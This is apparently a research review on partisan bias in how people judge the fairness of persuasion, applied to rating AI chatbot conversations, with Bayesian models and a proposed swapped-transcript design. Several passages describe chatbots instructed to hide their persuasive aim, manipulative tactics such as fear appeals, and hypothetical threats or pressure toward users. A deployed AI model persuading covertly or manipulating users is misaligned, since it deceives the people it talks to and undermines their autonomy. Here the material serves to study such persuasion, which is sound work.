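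Hostility to the other side may matter more than loyalty to one's own. In *Partisan Cues and Public Support for Democratic Norm Violations*, an endorsement from the opposing party reduced people's support for a breach of democratic norms, whatever the policy issue. Endorsements from their own party's leaders and supporters raised it less consistently. If ratings of persuasion work the same way, most of a congruence gap would come from marking down the other side's chatbot. The gap alone can't show this, because marking that chatbot down by a point produces the same gap as marking one's own side's chatbot up by a point. To distinguish the two, researchers would also need the assessors' ratings of similar conversations on issues where they had no side.

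### Does a welcome change of mind look more authentic?

Someone who reads a transcript sees both the persuader's behaviour and its effect on the listener. Her opinion of the listener's new view may affect whether she thinks he reached it himself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied a related judgment, asking when people think a change in someone's values reflects his "true self", the deepest and most essential part of him.

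In one experiment, 201 people read eight short stories about people who had changed. Four changed in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy. The other four changed in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment or from sexism to a belief in equality. Readers rated how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging. Liberals gave the liberal changes higher ratings than conservatives did, and conservatives gave the conservative changes higher ratings than liberals did.

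In the original experiment, the match between the reader's politics and the direction of the change accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings, leaving aside the other factors in the analysis. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the experiment with 803 Americans and found 35%. The replication let people call themselves independent or something else, while the original made everyone choose between liberal and conservative. That may have left more committed liberals and conservatives to compare. The replication also used a different rating scale. Neither change obviously explains a difference of this size, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its strength.

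A companion experiment used changes that most people would call good or bad, such as recovering from alcoholism or relapsing. People were more likely to attribute the good changes to a person's true self, and the replication found the same effect, though smaller. People may therefore see a welcome change as authentic even when it has nothing to do with politics.

These results suggest that a supporter of stricter gun laws may think the chatbot in the gun-control conversation helped the user realise what he had valued all along, while an opponent may think it talked him into a view that wasn't truly his. The opponent may therefore suspect manipulation, but this is a guess, because the stories described only what the person used to believe or do and what he believes or does now. They didn't mention a persuader or a method of persuasion for readers to judge.

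### The same unfairness from friends and opponents

People's standards can also depend on who acts unfairly. Psychologists often use a questionnaire to ask people how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. One consideration is whether "someone acted unfairly". Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling (2019), in *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations*, replaced "someone" with conservatives, liberals, corporations or the news media.

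In their largest test of political groups, with 452 Americans, some participants rated the relevance of unfair acts by a named group. The more conservative they were, the less relevance they gave to unfair acts by conservatives (r = −.42). For unfair acts by liberals, the correlation was weakly positive (r = .15). Other participants rated the relevance of unfair treatment of a group. The more conservative they were, the more relevance they gave to unfair treatment of conservatives (r = .23) and the less they gave to unfair treatment of liberals (r = −.33).

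Participants also rated how warmly they felt towards each group, from 0 to 100. When the analysis took these ratings into account, the political double standard over fairness almost disappeared. In Britain, where people on the left and right felt much the same about corporations and the news media, there was no reliable political double standard over the fairness of either. But the more warmly people there felt towards either one, the less they cared about its unfair acts (r = −.34 for corporations and −.24 for the news media).

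Party membership may therefore be a poor guide to assessors' bias on an issue that doesn't divide the parties. If researchers tell assessors which advocacy group ran the chatbot, they should also ask them how they feel about that group.

Each of the 452 participants answered the questions about one political group and one kind of organisation. The double standard tended to be about half as large when the two were from opposite sides (conservatives and the news media, for example) as when they were from the same side. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs made people more aware of their own inconsistency.

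These ratings are further from a legitimacy judgment than the ratings of nudges or campaign attacks, because participants could say that unfairness matters more when liberals commit it without calling any particular act unfair. Some participants may also have thought they were being asked whether it mattered that the people involved were liberals or conservatives. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that a double standard need not be irrational, because a group that keeps breaking its obligations may deserve stricter treatment.

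### From a described method to a whole conversation

In all of these studies, people with opposing politics judged the same acts, and their answers tended to favour their own side. But the researchers usually described the act for them in a sentence or two, such as a governor closing polling places or a company enrolling its staff automatically. A person reading a transcript has to identify the method before she can judge it. She must decide whether the question about the daughter's school was a fair way to make the danger vivid or an attempt to frighten the user, and her politics could affect how she describes the method as well as how she judges it.

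This might make the bias larger. Stevens and colleagues cite research in which people's prior commitments most influenced their reading of ambiguous material, and much of what an assessor reads will be ambiguous. But a transcript contains far more information than a short description does. The assessor may see the chatbot concede a point against its own case, or keep pressing after the user has asked it to stop. Participants in the nudge experiments had little information to weigh against their opinion of the goal.

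Unlike campaigns and presidents, which are openly partisan, a chatbot belongs to no party and may not reveal who is behind it. The first nudge experiment suggests that this does little to prevent partisan bias, because the experiment named no sponsor and the ratings still shifted with the nudge's goal.

Participants in that experiment also gave their opinion of a general method and were told to ignore the example. An assessor has to judge a particular use of a method, so she can't ignore what the chatbot said about guns.

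## Does the bias appear when people judge AI conversations?

The bias probably appears when people judge AI conversations, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. To do so, researchers would ask assessors for their position on an issue such as gun control, have them read transcripts of a chatbot arguing for each side, and compare their fairness ratings. In the closest studies, either the raters were the people the chatbot was trying to persuade, or outsiders rated something other than fairness.

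The results still suggest bias. Users who already agreed with a chatbot rated it more favourably, and in most cases the link was about as strong as the average Ditto and colleagues found for political material in general.

### Users rating the chatbot that tried to persuade them

The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran in July 2026, came closest to measuring fairness. They asked 1,500 UK adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for the policy. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

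One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third also saw the chatbot's aim and its instructions, which included hiding that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The researchers had chosen policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, so the 12.6-point rise is probably larger than it would be on an average issue.

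Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether their conversation partner had tried to manipulate them and whether the campaign behind it had used an acceptable approach. Learning the chatbot's aim raised the manipulation rating by 0.62 points and lowered the acceptability rating by 0.34, compared with the AI notice alone. Both changes are reasonable, since people have reason to object to a hidden purpose whether or not they support the policy.

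But the ratings also depended on what participants thought of the policy beforehand. The table compares two people whose initial views were 50 points apart, such as a supporter at 75 and an opponent at 25.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Supporter's rating minus opponent's | Effect of revealing the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tried to manipulate me | −0.47 | +0.62 |
| The campaign's approach is acceptable | +0.72 | −0.34 |
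| The organisation deserves distrust or penalties | −0.64 | +0.35 |
| I looked for flaws and argued back in my head | −1.06 | +0.49 |
| I felt angry or annoyed | −0.42 | +0.13 (could be chance) |

A 50-point difference in opinion mattered about twice as much for acceptability as learning that the campaign had hidden its purpose. Given the spread of opinions and ratings in the sample, these figures imply a correlation of roughly .26 between prior support and acceptability, close to Ditto and colleagues' average of .245. Prior support correlates more weakly with perceived manipulation, at about −.14. People's opinion of the cause may affect their answers less when the question is about manipulation. The correlation may also be weaker because manipulation was measured with a single question, which is noisier than the three-question acceptability rating.

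Opponents also reported looking harder for flaws, as Edwards and Smith's theory of disconfirmation bias predicts.

These differences may not all be due to bias, because supporters and opponents had different conversations. The chatbot's instructions were to win over people who disagreed and to make people who agreed "agree with it EVEN MORE", so it may have put more pressure on opponents. It also argued only in favor of each policy. If people tended to oppose the policies with the weakest evidence, opponents may have heard worse arguments and had good reason to rate the chatbot lower.

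In the policy conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, nearly half of the users who started on the opposite side from the chatbot had switched to its side by the time they gave their ratings, so they rated it as people who agreed with it. An assessor who only reads the transcript is more likely to keep her original position, so the gap could be larger among outsiders. It could also be smaller, because nobody has been trying to change her mind.

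### Chatbots that argued for both sides

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used one chatbot that was favourable towards the topic and another that was critical of it. Users with more favourable opinions of the topic found the favourable chatbot more persuasive (r = .27) and the critical one less persuasive (r = −.25). If these ratings had depended only on which chatbot argued better, people on both sides should have preferred the same one.

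Each chatbot changed opinions more among people who disagreed with it, which is unsurprising because people who already agree have less room to move. But users rated a chatbot as more persuasive when they agreed with it, so they seem to have been rating, in part, how much they agreed with what they read.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also steered chatbots in both directions, liberal and conservative. Democrats and Republicans moved towards the other side by similar amounts. A conversation that presented both sides left opinions about where they would have been with no conversation. The researchers call the effect "persuasive influence" to emphasise that nobody had chosen to receive persuasive messages. This lack of choice is a possible objection to the means of persuasion, but the experiment measured which side people chose, not whether they thought the chatbot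 had been fair.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue. In some versions, either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot used persuasion techniques to change their opinion. The campaign in these versions always disagreed with the respondent, so the answers can't show whether people would object less to the same techniques from a campaign they supported.

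### Telling users whose side the chatbot is on

DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct 2,144 users' misconceptions about subjects such as trade and rent control. They varied what the users believed about ChatGPT's politics but kept its instructions the same.

Before the conversation, one group read nothing, and a second read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. One of these groups also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

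Without a message about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% of users reversed their view completely. With the strongest message, agreement fell by 0.86 points and 22.1% reversed completely. Both messages about the opposing party reduced persuasion more than the general one, so users were reacting to the alleged side as well as to the mention of bias.

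Users who saw the strongest message also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by about 0.31 standard deviations. That rating may be accurate, because ChatGPT did persuade them less. They wrote and argued more than the group that read nothing, so their conversations were different. An assessor can't change a finished transcript, so if she rated it lower after hearing that the chatbot favoured the other party, the conversation itself couldn't explain the difference.

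The messages had their effect whether or not the misconception suited the user's party, so people's beliefs about the speaker can matter separately from whether they like the conclusion. Republicans who had read none of the messages were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Assessors who know which company made a chatbot may therefore begin with different expectations, even when the conversation is about another subject, such as rent control.

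### What outside readers have judged

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had outsiders judge replies to 100 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. For each post, three American annotators read a human reply that had changed the poster's mind and a reply written by the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. They said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply more likely to change the poster's view.

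The majority chose the AI's reply for 83 of the 100 posts. The table shows how the choice varied with agreement.

| Reply the annotators agreed with | Posts | Chose the human reply | Chose the AI reply | Share choosing the AI reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 | 84% |
| Only the human reply | 9 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Only the AI reply | 33 | 2 | 31 | 94% |

When annotators agreed with only one reply, they chose it for 37 of 42 posts. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because 31 of the 37 were AI replies, which they usually preferred anyway. The nine posts where they agreed only with the human reply are more informative. On those posts, they chose the AI reply 33% of the time, down from 84%. Nine posts is a very small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop.

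It is less clear that agreement caused the choice. Annotators said whether they agreed with a reply after reading it, so a persuasive reply may have changed their minds. Their agreement with the original post would be a better measure of their prior position, but Dönmez and Falenska break the choices down only by agreement with the replies. Both replies also argued against the post, so annotators weren't choosing between opposing sides.

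GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model might not win by the same margin. GPT-3.5-turbo's replies nearly always expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases like the one in the paper's title. A reader could find that considerate or ingratiating, and the annotators were not asked which they thought it was.

A much larger study, by the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, asked outsiders to judge the political slant of AI answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models' anonymised answers to 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning.

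Encouragingly, this shows that people can recognise a slant in their own favour. If partisans noticed only bias against them, Democrats would have called the answers neutral or right-leaning. Democrats and Republicans may still have disagreed about how far the answers leaned. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the perceived slant fell most among Republicans, which would make sense if they had seen more slant to begin with.

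However, a Democrat can notice that an answer favours her party and still think it fair, because she believes the facts favour her party too. The models were also answering questions and had not been told to change anyone's mind. The study is therefore better evidence of whether assessors can identify a chatbot's side than of whether they can judge its methods impartially.

Records of human debates could help answer the second question. On the website Debate.org, voters stated which side they agreed with before and after a debate, and scored the debaters' conduct separately from their arguments. Researchers could check whether voters gave better conduct scores to the debater they already agreed with. They would need to account for real differences in how the debaters behaved, and for voters choosing which debates to judge.

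### Transcripts that already argue both ways

The DeepMind experiment by Akbulut and colleagues produced many of the transcripts that a direct test would need. In both the UK and the US, for example, the model argued for police use of live facial recognition with some users and against it with others. The researchers recorded each user's position beforehand and asked afterwards whether the chatbot had been balanced. They report the average answer for each subject area and set of instructions, which doesn't show whether users who opposed the chatbot's position found it less balanced than users who supported it.

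An AI judge labelled the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. To check its labels, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 labels from human raters on 499 replies from 271 earlier or simulated conversations. The raters included crowd workers, members of the research team and professors who study manipulation and persuasion. The researchers describe the professors' expertise but don't mention any rater's political views.

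Raters' views on the policies could matter a great deal for the tactics the AI judge found most often: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which includes unfair blame. If a chatbot warns that facial recognition will put innocent people in jail, a rater who supports the technology may think this exaggerates the danger, while an opponent may think it reasonably summarizes what has already happened. If the chatbot instead warns that terrorists will go unnoticed without the technology, their judgments may be reversed. Such differences could explain some of the poor agreement between the experts and lay readers, but nobody can check without knowing what the raters thought about the policies.

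## Could it be reasonable to judge the other side's persuasion more harshly?

Judging the other side's persuasion more harshly can be reasonable when the assessor cannot check what the persuader said. Someone who thinks a claim is false has some reason to distrust whoever makes it, just as people would have reason to doubt a forecaster who predicted snow in July, even before checking the weather. This reasoning justifies some complaints about persuasion much better than others.

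### Suspicion without a motive

Suppose two assessors read the chatbot's claim that most gun owners already want tighter rules, and neither can look up the survey. The one who supports stricter laws gives the claim an 80% chance of being true, and the one who opposes them gives it 20%. Both believe that 20% of persuaders are misleading, and that a fair persuader would have a 90% chance of making the claim if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, while a misleading one would have a 90% chance either way.

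The supporter therefore expects a fair persuader to make the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her this chance that the persuader is misleading:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.74) = 0.23

The opponent expects a fair persuader to make the claim with probability 0.26, so the same calculation puts his suspicion at 0.46. He is twice as suspicious of the same sentence as she is, although both reasoned correctly and neither wanted a particular answer. If a second chatbot made a claim that he found likely and she didn't, their verdicts would swap. Researchers would then find a congruence gap of 23 percentage points that wasn't caused by motivated reasoning.

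| Assessor's prior belief in the claim | Chance the persuader is misleading | The same, if fair persuaders are often mistaken | After a check shows the claim is true | After a check shows it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 29% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 20% | 69% |
| 20% | 46% | 34% | 20% | 69% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on how often honest people get the facts right. In the third column, a fair persuader makes the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the gap falls to 5 points. This version may be more realistic, because sincere people are often wrong about contested political facts. Anyone who treats every falsehood from the other side as a sign of bad faith is assuming that honest people rarely make mistakes.

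The side a chatbot argues for is even weaker evidence of its honesty than its factual claims are. When researchers chose the side, as in the DeepMind experiment, an assessor who knows this can't infer anything from it, because the model would have argued for the other side if instructed to.

Once both assessors can check the survey, their verdicts agree, as the last two columns show. Correcting the Swift Boat accusation similarly narrowed the gap between Republicans and Democrats but didn't close it.

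Even reasonable suspicion may be useless to the person who asked for the verdict. A researcher who hires the two assessors wants to learn about the chatbot, but the difference between 23% and 46% comes entirely from the assessors' prior beliefs. Honest persuaders with unpopular views would also suffer, because if most assessors doubt a true claim, they will suspect anyone who makes it.

### A Bayesian model of myside bias

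Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, argue that it can be rational to find arguments for one's own side stronger than arguments for the other side. They measure an argument's strength by a likelihood ratio, x. This is the probability that the argument holds if the disputed claim is false, divided by the probability that it holds if the claim is true. An argument with x = 1/2 is twice as likely to hold if the claim is true, so it supports the claim. An argument with x above 1 counts against the claim.

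In their model, a reader with a prior belief b in the claim replaces x with a perceived ratio, x′:

x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how the reader's prior belief distorts the ratio. Take γ = 0.5 and an argument with x = 1/2. A neutral reader correctly treats the argument as twice as likely to hold if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who gives the claim an 80% chance treats it as three times as likely, and ends up 92% sure instead of the 89% she would reach without the distortion. A reader who starts at 20% treats it as only one and a half times as likely, and ends up at 27% instead of 33%. The formula reproduces three experimental findings: people overrate arguments for their view and underrate arguments against it, neutral people show little bias, and bias grows with conviction.

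So far this only describes the bias. To justify it, Baccini and Hartmann suggest that an argument prompts the reader to ask whether the claim fits her other beliefs. If a good fit is a sign of truth, she has two pieces of evidence, the argument and the fit, and x′ is their combined strength.

But the fit has to be new evidence. Baccini and Hartmann accept that a reader's sense of what fits also helps determine her prior belief. If she has already counted the fit there, she is counting it twice. They answer that she is now considering the fit in light of the argument. That may be true of someone who has never thought about gun laws, but it is less plausible for someone who has argued about them for years.

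The probability of a good fit must also depend on the reader's prior belief in a particular way. Under the equations, if she is 80% confident in the claim, it is 67% likely to fit her beliefs if it is true and 45% likely if it is false, so a good fit supports it. If she is only 20% confident, those probabilities are 67% and 89%. A good fit would then count against the claim, which contradicts the assumption that justified the model. One repair is to apply the equations only to the side of the question that the reader already believes.

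The model also makes a reader's conclusion depend on the order in which she reads the arguments. A neutral reader who meets two equally strong arguments, one for the claim and one against, should end where she began. But with γ = 0.5 and likelihood ratios of 1/2 and 2, she ends up 55% confident in the claim if she reads the supporting argument first and 45% confident if she reads it second. Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge this and say the model still needs experimental testing. It shows that myside bias could be rational under certain conditions, but it doesn't provide evidence that real readers meet them.

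### Should prior belief affect the rating of evidence?

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost deny that the bias in the meta-analysis is irrational. They also argue that talk of bias is incoherent without standards for accuracy and consistency. If a new study contradicts a great deal that a reader has good reason to believe, a mistake in the study is a likely explanation, even if she can't find it.

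*The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment by Koehler in which scientists rated research as better when its conclusions agreed with their own opinions. Bardolph and Coulson think this can be rational when a finding conflicts with an established body of knowledge, but that in other cases it could make agreement hard to reach. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it because it conflicts with well-established physics, but few claims about gun laws conflict with knowledge that secure.

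Ditto and colleagues reply that this objection confuses two steps in Bayes' theorem. A reader multiplies her prior odds for a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Her prior belief should affect the result, but only through the prior odds. If she also uses it to decide how good the evidence is, she counts it twice. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* makes the same point, that the theorem requires people to combine their prior belief with new information independently. Ditto and colleagues warn that someone who judged evidence only by whether it agreed with her could never discover that she was wrong.

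Real readers are less extreme than that. Bardolph and Coulson asked 141 students in California to rate three arguments for and three against either animal testing or the death penalty. The students rated their own side's arguments as stronger, but their opinions still tended to move towards the side with the better arguments, as rated by earlier groups with a fairly even spread of opinion.

The two assessors in the worked example follow Ditto and colleagues' rule and still reach different verdicts. They agree that the chatbot's statement had a probability of 0.9 if the claim about gun owners is true and 0.26 if it is false, so each multiplies their odds by about 3.5. The supporter's belief in the claim rises from 80% to 93%. The opponent's rises from 20% to 46%, even though he suspects the persuader.

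But whether the persuader is misleading is a second conclusion, which depends on both the statement and the assessor's prior belief, and the rule allows prior belief to affect conclusions. Ditto and colleagues' reply is therefore strong when people mark down a research method they can see in full, but much weaker when they must guess whether a source is honest.

Ditto and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that someone with little knowledge of a policy may reasonably rely on a party she trusts. They don't extend the excuse to judgments of a specific act, and they cite three studies in which people judged the same act differently:

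- A mark on a ballot looked more like a valid vote when it favoured the participant's candidate.
- A dirty campaign trick seemed more wrong when the other party used it.
- A video of a protest seemed closer to the legal definition of intimidation when participants opposed the cause.

Partisans may have reason to think that the other side uses unfair tactics more often, but that gives them no reason to think the same tactic is more unfair when the other side uses it.

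Most people seem to agree that such patterns are biased. Ditto and colleagues described one of four experimental results to each of 401 Americans. For every result, more than 90% of the people told about it called it biased, and the figure was 98% for the result in which people rated a study's methods by its conclusion. This is useful evidence of what people mean by bias, but it can't settle the dispute with Baron and Jost, since few people would think through the statistical defence before answering.

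### Separating motive from belief

A reader might judge an unwelcome study harshly because she wants it to be wrong or because she expects it to be wrong. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often can't distinguish the two. Random assignment ensures that the groups are alike beforehand. But switching a study's result, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did, or a policy's sponsor, as Cohen did, changes both whether the reader likes the conclusion and whether it fits her beliefs or comes from a source she trusts. The nudge experiments have the same weakness.

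Several other designs test this better. Uhlmann (2011), in *Post hoc rationalism*, cites research in which people judged evidence with less bias after a boost to their self-image. Feeling good about oneself provides no information about the death penalty, so a purely Bayesian reader shouldn't change her ratings of the evidence.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, directly removed the effect of prior belief. He gave about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects including whether gun reform had reduced homicides. For each question, participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and had to estimate whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

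Participants had said both directions were equally likely, so the message contained no information about its source. This puts everyone in the 50% row of the table above, where the supporter and the opponent agree. Yet participants thought messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The bias appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and found the same pattern.

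This is good evidence that people judge a source's honesty partly by what they want to be true, and honesty is closer to legitimacy than the strength of an argument is. But a one-line message about a number is very different from a ten-minute conversation. We also can't compare the 9 points directly with the 23 points in the worked example to find what share of a real gap is motivated.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more realistic material and found less evidence of motivated reasoning. They showed Americans real ballot proposals, with reasons for or against them and endorsements from politicians of either party. A rational reader should reach the same view whether she sees the reasons or the endorsement first. If loyalty distorts her reading of the reasons, an endorsement from her own party should matter more when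 she sees it before the reasons.

In one experiment by Little and Nunnari, participants rated reasons as more persuasive when these agreed with their prior view, even though a cleaner test found no sign of motivated reasoning. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari told people to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% when people knew their side from the start.

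Like participants in the first experiment, an assessor only has to evaluate. But the proposals in that experiment had supporters and opponents in both parties, and many participants would have had no strong view until they saw an endorsement. An assessor with firm views on gun control has a side before she reads anything, so changing the order of the information wouldn't remove her motive.

### Which complaints depend on the facts about guns?

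Belief mattered in the worked example because the assessors couldn't see dishonesty directly. They had to infer it from a clue, and the value of that clue depended on whether the claim was likely to be true. But an assessor can read a threat in the chatbot's own words, and whether gun laws are effective has no bearing on whether the chatbot made one.

The table therefore groups the grounds for calling persuasion unfair by whether the assessor's beliefs about guns should affect her answer. The last column assumes that the two chatbots she compares did the same thing.

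| Ground | Example | Should her beliefs about guns matter? | Likely meaning of a congruence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A wrong figure for firearm deaths | Yes, until she can check the figure | Different beliefs, bias or both |
| Omission | No mention of guns used in self-defence | Yes, in deciding what was true and important | Different beliefs, bias or both |
| Exaggerated danger | The question about the daughter's school | Yes, in estimating the danger | Different beliefs, bias or both |
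| Hidden identity | The chatbot claims to be a local parent | No | Bias |
| Threat | "I'll tell your neighbours how you voted" | No | Bias |
| Pressure | The chatbot continues after the user asks it to stop | No | Bias |

It is harder to settle whether a chatbot misled by omission than whether it said something inaccurate. A chatbot can't mention everything, so an omission is misleading only if it leaves out something true that would matter to the user's decision. If a conversation about guns leaves out self-defence, an assessor who thinks people often stop crimes with guns will see a serious gap, while one who thinks they rarely do will see a sensible choice of material. A list of agreed facts would narrow this disagreement, but the two might still differ over how much weight self-defence deserves.

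An assessor needs to see the operator's instructions to judge, independently of the facts about guns, whether a chatbot is hiding who runs it. Without them, she may guess who runs it from the side it takes. That guess could be sensible if one side's groups do run more anonymous chatbots, but her view of whether gun laws work still shouldn't affect it.

People's politics can affect how they judge the grounds in the bottom half of the table. Viewers of the protest video, for example, disagreed about intimidation, one of these grounds, depending on their view of the cause. A gap on these grounds is therefore better evidence of bias than a gap on accuracy, and a single question about whether the chatbot was "fair" would mix the two kinds of gap.

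### Can high stakes make harsh methods fair?

A supporter of stricter laws might accept everything above and still defend the question about the daughter's school. She could say that which methods are acceptable depends on what is at stake. Most people would accept a neighbour lying to a violent man about where his wife is hiding, or frightening someone into leaving a burning house. She may think that if looser gun laws will cause thousands of deaths, some emotional pressure is acceptable when opposing them but wrong when promoting them. Her two verdicts would then follow from the same moral principle, applied to different consequences.

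But her opponent can use the same principle. If he believes that stricter laws will leave families defenceless against intruders, he would excuse the chatbot that she condemns. Each would be using their own answer to the disputed question to decide how people may argue about it. Rules for fair persuasion are most useful when people disagree about the stakes, and this principle fails in those cases.

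The emergencies are also poor comparisons for a user deciding what he thinks about gun laws. He has time to weigh reasons, unlike the person in the burning house, who would probably thank the neighbour afterwards. The decision is his to make, and he has done nothing to forfeit an honest conversation, whereas the violent man has no right to the information he wants.

Even if the stakes justified misleading him, the chatbot would still have misled him. People can recognise that a lie was justified without calling it honest. An assessor who thinks the cause was important enough can say both that the chatbot used unfair means and that she would have used them too.

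## How does swapping the direction of a transcript measure the bias?

Researchers can measure the bias by keeping a chatbot's methods the same, changing only the side it argues for, and asking people on both sides of the issue to rate how fair each version is. This works only if the methods match and assessors can check the facts. Nobody seems to have run this test on AI conversations, so the worked example below uses invented ratings.

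### Writing the two versions

A good topic divides people fairly evenly, lets a chatbot use the same methods on either side, and has two specific conclusions. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had students and language models debate government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing view. Some students said they weren't familiar with the distinction, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that a shared opening claim might have worked better. With a claim like "The law should require background checks for private gun sales", a person or a chatbot knows exactly what to defend or attack.

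If the left-wing version always argues for a new law and the right-wing version always argues against one, researchers can't tell whether assessors prefer the left or prefer change. Chatbots may also write more readily in favour of a proposal than against it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six language models on 107 political issues in Sweden. When the issues were worded neutrally, most of Grok's texts were supportive on 50 issues, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The wording and choice of issues could explain this. Still, a balanced set of topics would include some where the left wants the new law, such as gun control, and some where the right does, such as requiring voters to show identification.

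To make a pair of edited twins, a researcher writes one conversation, then makes a copy and changes only what the opposite conclusion requires. The two gun chatbots from earlier are a rough example. If one doubles the true figure for firearm deaths, the other should double the true figure for gun use in self-defence. The user's replies also have to match. If he raises three objections before giving way in one version, he should do the same in the other, because a chatbot that keeps arguing with a reluctant user looks pushier than one whose user agrees at once.

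*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes rules for generating political questions that would also help in writing swapped transcripts. Under these rules, neither side's questions should be consistently more extreme, hostile or emotional, and left-leaning positions shouldn't always be described in terms of compassion and right-leaning ones in terms of punishment. It would be easy to make that mistake with guns by having one chatbot talk about grieving families and the other about shooting burglars.

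A chatbot can also sound left-wing or right-wing regardless of the position it argues for. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) separated political style from position by having left-wing and right-wing users each argue for both progressive and conservative positions to an AI. In one version of the experiment, left-wing users were 9.4 percentage points more likely than right-wing users to persuade the AI, even when they defended the same position. Human assessors might react to political style too. To test this, researchers could add a version in which the chatbot argues for stricter gun laws in conservative terms, perhaps as a way of supporting the police.

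### Checking that the methods match

Before anyone rates fairness, people other than the raters should check the pairs, and a checklist makes this easier. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can tilt a text towards one side, such as calling one side's source "the respected analyst" and the other's "the partisan blogger", or hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly. Checkers could count how often each technique appears in each version.

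Counting is a less reliable way to measure how frightening a passage is, and checkers have political views of their own. It is safer to give checkers the real risks of school shootings and break-ins, and ask only whether the two chatbots exaggerated them equally. Dropping every pair on which left-wing and right-wing checkers disagree is riskier. If they disagree because of the bias that researchers want to measure, this would remove the topics with the most bias and make the average bias look too small.

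Researchers can show that the versions match closely enough with an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then test whether the real one is smaller. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small check can miss a large difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned an equivalence test for perceived manipulation, with a limit of 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

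### Who reads which version?

Assessors should state their positions before they read anything, because a persuasive transcript could change their minds. They should give their views on gun laws rather than their party. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate AI answers, defined the two sides separately for each issue instead of sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives.

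Asking people only about guns might reveal the subject of the experiment or fix their answers in their minds, so researchers can include questions on other topics. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) asked people about feminism alongside social media and climate change.

Each assessor then reads only one version of a conversation. If she read both, she would probably notice the matching passages and score them similarly, even if she would have scored them differently when reading each alone. The double standard that Eriksson and colleagues found was also smaller when people answered about groups from opposite sides.

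Each rater should still read conversations on several topics, with the direction varying at random. With eight topics, she might read four conversations that argue for her side and four against it. Researchers can then compare her ratings of the two kinds, which removes the effect of her being a harsh or lenient rater.

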